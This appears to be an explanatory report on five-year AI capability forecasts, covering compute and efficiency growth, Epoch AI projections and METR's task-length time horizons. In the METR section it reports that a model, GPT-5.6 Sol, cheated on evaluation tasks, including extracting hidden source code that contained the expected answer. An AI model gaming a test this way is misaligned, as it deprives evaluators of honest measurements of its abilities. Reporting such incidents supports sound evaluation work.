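# Five-year forecasts of AI capability: what experts project, how far they disagree, and how earlier forecasts fared

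## What does it mean to say that AI will be many times more capable in five years?

Forecasts of AI capability are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do at a stated later date. Most published five-year forecasts run to 2030, and a few run to 2031. Some give the year in which a machine will be able to do a certain job, and some give a test score for a certain year. Company leaders often prefer to give a single factor by which AI will have grown, such as a thousand. This factor, called a capability multiplier, is meaningful only if they also state what is being measured, over what period, and from what starting date.

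Two executives have used "1000x" to describe growth in different things. In November 2025 Amin Vahdat, who leads AI infrastructure at Google, told employees that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (2025). Serving capacity is the computing power that answers users' requests. A thousandfold rise would let Google handle far more users or far heavier requests, but could leave the underlying model no more capable than before. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects "another 1000x in effective compute by the end of 2028", according to a LinkedIn post quoted in Technology Magazine's *Mustafa Suleyman*. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the improvement in training methods since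 some reference date.

The starting date matters as much as the measure. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026), a post about a keynote by the chip maker's chief executive, Lisa Su, looks five years ahead and advertises a "10,000x" increase in AI compute, meaning the combined speed of all the AI hardware in the world. But AMD counts from 2022, when the total was about one zettaflop (10^21 operations a second). AMD estimates that the total had already reached nearly 100 zettaflops by January 2026. Its projected 10,000 zettaflops would be only about a hundredfold rise from there, or about 2.5x a year, which is slower than the growth since 2022.

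Other claims aren't tied to any measure. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, defines "artificial superintelligence" as being 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*. Quartz reported that at an earlier shareholders' meeting he said he expected such systems within a decade. Elon Musk said in an interview that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", according to The Indian Express's *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. Nobody has a unit for measuring how many times smarter one mind is than another, or for adding up the intelligence of everyone alive, so no later observation could prove either man right or wrong.

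### Inputs, measured ability and effects

Most of the very large multipliers describe inputs, the resources used to make and run AI. The basic input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (one FLOP is one operation). Chip makers use nearly the same word for operations per second, so AMD's zettaflops measure speed. A second input is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, last updated in October 2026, puts the growth of training compute at more than 4x a year. It puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 3x a year, since the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years. Multiplied together, these give 12x more effective compute each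 year. At that rate a thousandfold rise takes a little under three years, so Suleyman's figure is roughly what the existing trend would produce between early 2026 and the end of 2028.

Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind instead counts AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. In an essay that a Russian technology site summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026) ("What comes after AGI"), he estimates that the available hardware may be able to run over a thousand times as many agents by 2030 and over a billion times as many within a decade. He adds that if past trends hold, an intellectual task that takes $1 billion of computing today might take $1,000 in ten years. Both estimates concern the supply of machine labour, and Genewein notes that groups of agents lose efficiency to coordination as they grow, so a thousand times as many agents of the same quality may do much less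 than a thousand times the work.

Evaluators usually measure AI ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from another. The time horizon, a measure associated with the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Because the time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, "ten times longer" has a plain meaning. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As with temperatures in Celsius, the zero point of the ECI is arbitrary, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not.

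*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. OpenAI has lately favoured another measure of progress, perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. The lowest possible value is 1, so a model at 10 can improve at most tenfold on this scale, whatever else it learns to do.

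AI's effects on the world can also be measured. One is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research goes when AI systems do part of it. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop that might pack three to five years of progress into less than one. A speed-up multiplies the pace of research, not the level of capability, so AI research that runs at four times its normal pace for one year ends up three years ahead of schedule. Another effect is revenue. Altman has called more compute the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth*. Compute does affect revenue, but so do prices, competitors and what customers find worth paying for.

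### Why a thousandfold input need not give a thousandfold ability

Performance has usually climbed by roughly equal steps for each tenfold rise in compute. 80,000 Hours describes this pattern across many tasks and benchmarks, and researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In its simplest form the relation is

score = starting score + k × log10(compute ÷ starting compute),

where k is the number of points that each tenfold rise adds. Take an invented model that scores 40% on some test, with k equal to 10 points. A thousandfold rise in compute is three tenfold steps, so the score goes to 70%. The same event now supports several honest multipliers. Compute grew 1,000 times, the score grew 1.75 times, and the share of wrong answers halved. Something similar holds for the compute that a finished model spends while it thinks about a question. When OpenAI let its reasoning model o1 think for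 up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems rose in a straight line and not a hundredfold.

Test scores also cannot exceed 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, o1 scored 70% in 2024, about the same as those experts. No model can score more than 1.43 times as high. A trend that is a straight line on a logarithmic axis must flatten before it reaches 100%, and the simple formula above fails near that limit.

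Ability does not always grow less than its inputs suggest, because a small gain on one measure can be a large gain on another. If a single error ruins a task and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its reliability to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but the task it has an even chance of finishing becomes ten times as long, at about 693 steps. This example is simplified, since real tasks allow some recovery from errors. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute grew about 300,000 times from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. Over that period, OpenAI's models went from staying on topic for a couple of paragraphs to beating most high-school students at college entrance exams. Few people would call that change small, though exam scores cannot rise 300,000-fold.

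### From a yearly rate to a five-year multiplier

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g^5 in five years. If its doubling time is d, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a period T, with T and d in the same unit. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones. Growth of 4x a year gives 4^5 = 1,024 after five years, while growth of 3x a year gives 3^5 = 243. A forecaster who assumes 4x when the true rate is 3x will therefore overestimate five-year growth by a factor of more than four.

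The second formula also provides a check on Vahdat's target. Doubling every six months means ten doublings in five years, or 1,024x, but only eight in four years, or 256x. At that rate, capability would reach his target in five years, but not in four, the short end of his "four to five years".

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Factor after five years | A quantity with about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
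| 1.49x | 1.7 years | 7.3 | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 100 | World AI computing speed, projected (AMD) |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 243 | Algorithmic efficiency (80,000 Hours) |
| 4x | 6 months | 1,024 | Google's serving capacity, as a target (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 3,125 | Training compute of leading language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
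| 12x | 3.3 months | 248,832 | Effective compute (80,000 Hours) |

Some sources use a third notation, orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI gives the growth of chip performance per dollar as 1.49x a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, and 0.17 OOM a year. Over five years, these give factors of 7.3, 7.7 and 7.1, which differ only because of rounding. The estimates for training compute differ more. Epoch AI's 5x a year compounds to 3,125x over five years, while the "more than 4x" from 80,000 Hours compounds to more than 1,024x.

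Trend extrapolation projects any of these rates forward by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The arithmetic is exact, but the rate may not hold. 80,000 Hours thinks spending on compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

### How to read a forecast with probabilities

Careful forecasters give a range of outcomes instead of a single number. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If someone's forecast for when AI will gain a certain ability has a 25th percentile of 2029, a median of 2032 and a 75th percentile of 2040, that person sees a one-in-four chance that it comes before 2029, an even chance that it comes between 2029 and 2040, and a one-in-four chance that it comes later or never. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that does almost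 all cognitive tasks better than humans) by 2035 at more than 50%, which implies a median before 2035.

The median and the average of a forecast can differ widely when growth compounds. If a forecaster considers yearly growth of 2x, 3x and 4x equally likely, the five-year factors are 32, 243 and 1,024. The median is 243, but the average is 433 because the fastest case makes up most of the sum.

A conditional forecast applies only if some other event occurs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that "if the exponential continues" AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. That sentence doesn't include a probability that the exponential will continue. To get an overall probability, a reader has to multiply the conditional probability by the probability that the condition is met. For example, if a forecaster gives a 50%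 chance that a technology arrives by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and a 90% chance that it arrives this century, the overall chance that it arrives by 2050 is 45%.

One person's uncertainty about a forecast is different from disagreement among forecasters. Ten forecasters might all give 2035 as their median, each with a middle half that stretches from 2029 to 2045. In another group of ten, five might feel sure of 2029 and five of 2041. The median of the members' answers is 2035 in both groups. A chart that shows only the spread of the members' medians would make the first group look certain, even though each member is unsure. Before interpreting a published range, it helps to know whether it shows individual uncertainty or disagreement.

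### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know how the systems work, but that alone doesn't make them good at assigning probabilities to dates. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and most are not AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys both groups, along with the public, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, some of which have since resolved, meaning that the observed outcome has settled them. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a prediction and combine the predictions into a group forecast that is updated over time. Trend modellers fit curves to data on compute and test scores, and Epoch AI's *The future of AI* collects much of that institute's trend modelling.

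Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they have products to sell and investors to persuade. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, partly because AI hardware seemed to be growing tenfold a year. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims who offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times, treats this as the same prediction with a later date. That is slightly unfair, since the newer prediction covers only digital work, but neither came with a probability, and the first was based partly on a multiplier for hardware.

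## How much more computing power will go into AI by 2030?

The most detailed public projection of training compute is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025. It assumes that the compute used to train notable models, which has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, will keep growing at that rate until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 10^29 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020, at about 10^18 operations a second, would need over 3,000 years to do that much computation. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch's summary of the same work, projects that the 2030 models would use thousands of times more compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

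The report also describes the 2030 run as 1,000 times larger than "today's" largest, which puts today's largest at about 10^26 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed that mark was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be only 200 times larger, and growth of about 3.2x a year would get there by the start of 2030. Training runs could therefore grow somewhat more slowly than projected and still reach 10^29 FLOP on time.

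Such a run would need about 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, which only the largest power plants generate, and a cluster costing over $100 billion (the full report puts the investment at $200 billion). The power drawn by the largest runs grows more slowly than their compute, at 2.1x a year. Runs have also become longer, so the energy each one uses grows about 3x a year. The remaining growth in compute, roughly 1.5x a year, presumably comes from hardware that does more arithmetic with the same energy.

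Epoch AI estimated these yearly rates from past data, which is incomplete because developers often keep their training compute secret. The projection assumes that the rates hold for five more years, that developers have or will find methods that work at such a scale, and that investors keep paying. The figures for power and cost show what the compute trend would require if it continued, but they don't independently confirm that it will.

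### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI examines several constraints that could stop the trend, including power. It acknowledges that supplying 10 GW to one training run would be an enormous organisational challenge, and that runs needing more than a few gigawatts may not be achievable by 2030. Developers could build off-grid gas plants or solar farms with batteries, and they have begun to spread single runs across several data centres. Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to hold any developer back before 2028.

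The total installed capacity of leading AI chips grows about 2.3x a year, which is slower than training compute. According to the report, individual runs can still grow faster than the total because a frontier run (one for a model among the most capable of its time) occupies only about 2.5% of that capacity while it lasts. But if runs stay equally long and grow 4x a year, a single run will occupy 40% of the world's AI chips after five years. At 5x a year the share would be about 120%, which is impossible, so the top of the report's own range requires longer runs or faster chip production.

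The supply of training data also looks tight. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7x a year, and the stock of public text written by people is between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens (words or word fragments). Developers could use all of it before 2030, perhaps even before 2027. Epoch AI still doesn't expect them to run out of training material. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, and models can generate training data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 37 trillion a year. Synthetic data is easiest to trust where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, and nobody knows how far its benefits extend beyond such fields.

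According to the report, funding is the largest uncertainty. Revenue at the leading AI companies had been growing 2x to 3x a year. If that continued, they would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, enough to justify a $100 billion cluster. This argument is partly circular because the revenue is supposed to pay for the better models that generate it, so if either falls short, the other probably will too.

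### What 2026 has added

Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3x a year.

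An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that and used the whole of the largest site for two months, it would total about 3×10^27 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what Epoch AI projects for 2030. If the largest site's computing power grew 3.3x a year, it would reach the level needed for the projected run in about three years, in late 2029. However, the next big site on the list, Meta's Hyperion, should reach only 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Unless someone else opens a larger site first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

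Spending has also stayed on trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Epoch AI's November figures show the cost of training rising 3.5x a year, while the 2025 report used 2.5x. Over five years, the cost would grow 525-fold at the newer rate and 98-fold at the older one.

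Chip production is the tighter constraint. An AI chip needs logic circuits from an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and special packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the packaging share has fallen to 80–85% after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC added capacity, but that the memory shortage is expected to last through 2027.

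AI companies are already outbidding phone makers for factory space, as the low figure for logic suggests they could. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites projections by the research firm SemiAnalysis for N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process. They put AI's share of output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. After that, AI companies can take little more capacity from phones, so further growth will have to come from new production lines or better chips.

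The evidence on training runs is less clear. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then use post-training to teach it to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One explanation is that even the richest companies have to wait for data centres, which would make the pause temporary. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 had. Compute may also have moved to post-training, which would slow pretraining without slowing the total. Epoch AI still reports that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, but it has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so that rate mostly describes earlier years. There are real signs that pretraining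 has slowed, but outsiders can't tell by how much or whether the slowdown has ended.

### Why the present rate cannot last much beyond 2030

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, and the world's total about 3x. If the top two companies hold 20% of the total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

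From then on they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. If the spare capacity ran out as early as 2027, AI investment may be about $1 trillion by then. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, so keeping up growth of 4x a year would require spending to rise about 2.7x a year. By 2030 it would be around $19 trillion, nearly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

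The length of training runs sets a second limit. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. However, Epoch AI's 2025 report cites signs that runs have settled at around two months. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

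Progress could continue under either limit. With flat spending, companies would still add more and better chips every year and train new models on the chips they have. But a forecaster who extends growth of 4x or 5x a year to 2035 has to explain where the money would come from.

### How fast do training methods improve?

Effective compute depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as the amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because that requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. Testing this directly would mean training an enormous model with the methods of 2015, and nobody is going to spend that much money on it.

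One approach is to fit a statistical model to many past results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of adjustable parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited N and D. The other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a given model size and dataset count for more in 2023 than in 2012. From the fitted growth rates they calculated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. That is 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. Their 95% interval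 of 5 to 14 months corresponds to anything from 5.3x down to 1.8x.

The weak point is the assumption that methods depend only on the date, which implies that every company has equally good methods at any moment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that an assumption of this kind could have led one published estimate to overstate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Epoch AI recalculated the interval for the 2024 study with newer data and got 1.5x to 64x a year.

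The other approach is to pick a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures performance by the average score on ten benchmarks and draws a separate line for each score level. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16x a year. Averaging the lines with weights chosen by the author gives 57x, which the title rounds to 60x.

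The individual lines range from about 2x a year at one level to 30,000x at another, and some rest on only two or three record-setting models. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said this spread proved the method unreliable. He also thought newer models were more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. The author reran the analysis without two suspect models and got an average of 44x and the same median of 16x. Both agreed that 3x is too low for what the post measures. The author's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

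Some of the gap between 3x and 60x arises because the 2024 study stops in 2023 and counts only pretraining, while the MIRI analysis includes post-training, which has changed a great deal since then. The estimates also depend on the performance level chosen as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes methods look unimportant, since early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A hard target makes methods look more important, because early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

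The lower estimates agree more closely, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they are based on different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three halving times: eight months from Ho and colleagues, for pretraining; six months from a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei; and seven and a half months from a study of the falling prices companies charge for open models.

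### Catching up is cheaper than leading

The MIRI post measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best performance achievable with a given budget. Forecasting the most capable systems in 2030 requires the rate of frontier progress.

Catching up is probably faster, because followers know the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader. One way to learn is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency relies on the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation alone also cannot produce a model better than any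 that exists.

A high catch-up rate is therefore better evidence of how soon other companies and individuals can build their own version of today's best model than of how good the best model of 2030 will be. The two are hard to separate in practice because most estimates draw on the same released models. In the same newsletter essay, the Epoch AI researcher's best guess for all training is about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and he warns that this guess could easily change from day to day.

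### The five-year product

At the usual growth rates of 4x a year for compute and 3x a year for efficiency, effective compute grows about 250,000-fold in five years. That is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate of the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The next table keeps compute at 4x a year and changes only the efficiency.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Efficiency after five years | Effective compute after five years |
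|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of the range (Epoch AI) | 32x | about 33,000x |
| 3x | Statistical model (Ho and colleagues) | 243x | about 250,000x |
| 10x | Best guess (Epoch AI) | 100,000x | about 100 million x |
| 16x | Catch-up, median (MIRI) | about 1 million x | about 1 billion x |
| 60x | Catch-up, weighted average (MIRI) | about 780 million x | about 800 billion x |

Uncertainty about efficiency is much larger than uncertainty about compute. If efficiency improves 3x a year, raising compute growth from 4x to 5x a year only triples the combined five-year gain, to about 760,000x. If compute instead grew 2.5x a year, the current growth rate of new chip capacity, the gain would be about 24,000x.

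The last two rows are included as a warning, because they use a catch-up rate in place of a frontier rate. They also fail a sanity check. If the compute needed to match a model fell 60x a year for five years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost 13 cents. At 3x a year, it would cost about $410,000. A rate of 60x may well describe two unusual years, but it is hard to believe that it would hold for five.

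### Do gains in efficiency compound?

Multiplying 3x by itself five times assumes that each year's improvements compound with all the earlier ones, but they may not. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed to train a model in mathematics to a tenth in one year, another does the same for programming the next year, and a third for legal work the year after. Each skill would then take a tenth as much computing power to train, but an index that recorded a tenfold gain every year would show a thousandfold gain over the three years.

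Evidence also suggests that the gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared small models they trained with old and new methods. Replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16 FLOP. They extrapolate that at 2023 compute levels, all the improvements together cut it by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of that reduction, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest. The many smaller inventions they tested contribute little.

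If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from one or two old ideas that helped more as models grew. The 4x growth in compute and the 3x growth in efficiency would then not be independent. When growth in compute slows, growth in efficiency would slow too, and both would reduce the five-year product. However, none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, so the results for 2023 rely on extrapolating the trend across five more orders of magnitude.

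Epoch AI answers part of the objection by comparing two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and growth in scale can't explain the difference. A trick that helps with only one subject can't explain much of it either, because MMLU covers many. Judging by how much extra compute earlier GPT models needed for similar improvements, the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year.

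So some gains accumulate, at a rate that fits the usual 3x. But gpt-oss-20b is a small model, and OpenAI could have distilled it from one of its far larger ones. Part of its advantage may therefore come from catching up with existing models, which takes fewer resources than advancing beyond them. Better training data probably also explains much of the improvement, and data chosen to suit a test's questions can raise the score more than it raises general ability.

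## Where does the trend in task length lead?

Effective compute describes what developers put into a model, but nobody can work out from it which jobs the model will be able to do. METR's time horizon comes closer to showing this because it measures a model's ability in human working time. The time horizon has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, so the trend is easy to extend to 2031. The projected time horizons are enormous and depend heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses.

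### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data files should be converted into another format, then write a program to convert them. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions. A computer can score every task.

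METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, with tools that let it run programs and edit files. METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a logistic curve to the results:

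p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

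For 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line,

ln h = a + b × date,

which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / b. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Across that period Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

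The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the length of time an AI system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

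### The first extrapolation and the readings since

Kwa and colleagues estimated when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as a person does. Extending the trend gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, with a central estimate of mid-2029. The newest models lay above the trend line, and a line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 moves the date up to 2027 or even late 2026. That line used only seven models, and the researchers had little confidence in it.

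Later models have also been above the trend line. A trend that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 would be at about 2.6 hours in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of 12 hours.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, and it considers the new collection better.

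Even the larger collection soon proved too easy. It contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks. In a note on its statistics, METR (2026) showed that its highest estimates had become fragile. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths could be inflating it by about another 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

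In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

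*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, presents new results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would be able to finish tasks that take a working month after two more doublings, or a little over seven months, which would be around two years ahead of the central estimate from 2025. Because the tasks changed, the increase from 12 hours to a week can't safely be treated as a measured rate of growth.

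### Five years at three different speeds

METR's January revision gives three doubling times, each for a different start date in the data. The table extends each trend five years (1,826 days) from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, to February 2031. It counts a working year as twelve months of 167 hours.

| Data used | Doubling time | Factor after five years | What 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 630x | 3.8 working years |
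| Since 2023, slow end of the interval | 161 days | about 2,600x | 16 working years |
| Since 2023, best estimate | 131 days | about 16,000x | 96 working years |
| Since 2023, fast end of the interval | 107 days | about 137,000x | 820 working years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 1.6 million x | 9,600 working years |

The fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 2.2, but they give five-year results that differ by a factor of about 2,500. Even with only the data since 2023, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and its two ends give five-year results that differ by a factor of more than 50. The interval covers only chance variation in the tasks and attempts and doesn't allow for a change in the trend itself.

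Later fits have barely changed the middle figure. The writer Dror Poleg reports METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) also uses 129 days, which would multiply task length by about 18,000 over five years. The paper describes its projections as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what software customers will do. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November would multiply task length by about 100,000 over the same period.

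The rate since 2024 is the weakest basis for a five-year projection, because it covers the shortest period and depends most on the longest task lengths measured, which METR trusts least. The rate since 2019 covers the longest period, but models have outpaced it for two years. The rate since 2023 is therefore the most reasonable of the three, though a projection based on it has a margin of error of at least tenfold in either direction.

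The three rates give much more similar forecasts for the near future. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches a working month in January 2027 at the fastest rate, in June 2027 at the middle rate and in February 2028 at the slowest. Those dates span only 13 months, and evaluators could in principle check them by setting people month-long tasks.

Nobody could check a horizon of 96 years in that way. METR counts something as a task only if it is a coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up and do in parallel. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A single task of 96 working years would be too long for one person to finish and too tightly connected to divide among several. At the rate since 2023, the horizon would pass a 40-year career in about August 2030. The trend can be extrapolated further, but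 the result would no longer correspond to time that a person could spend on a task.

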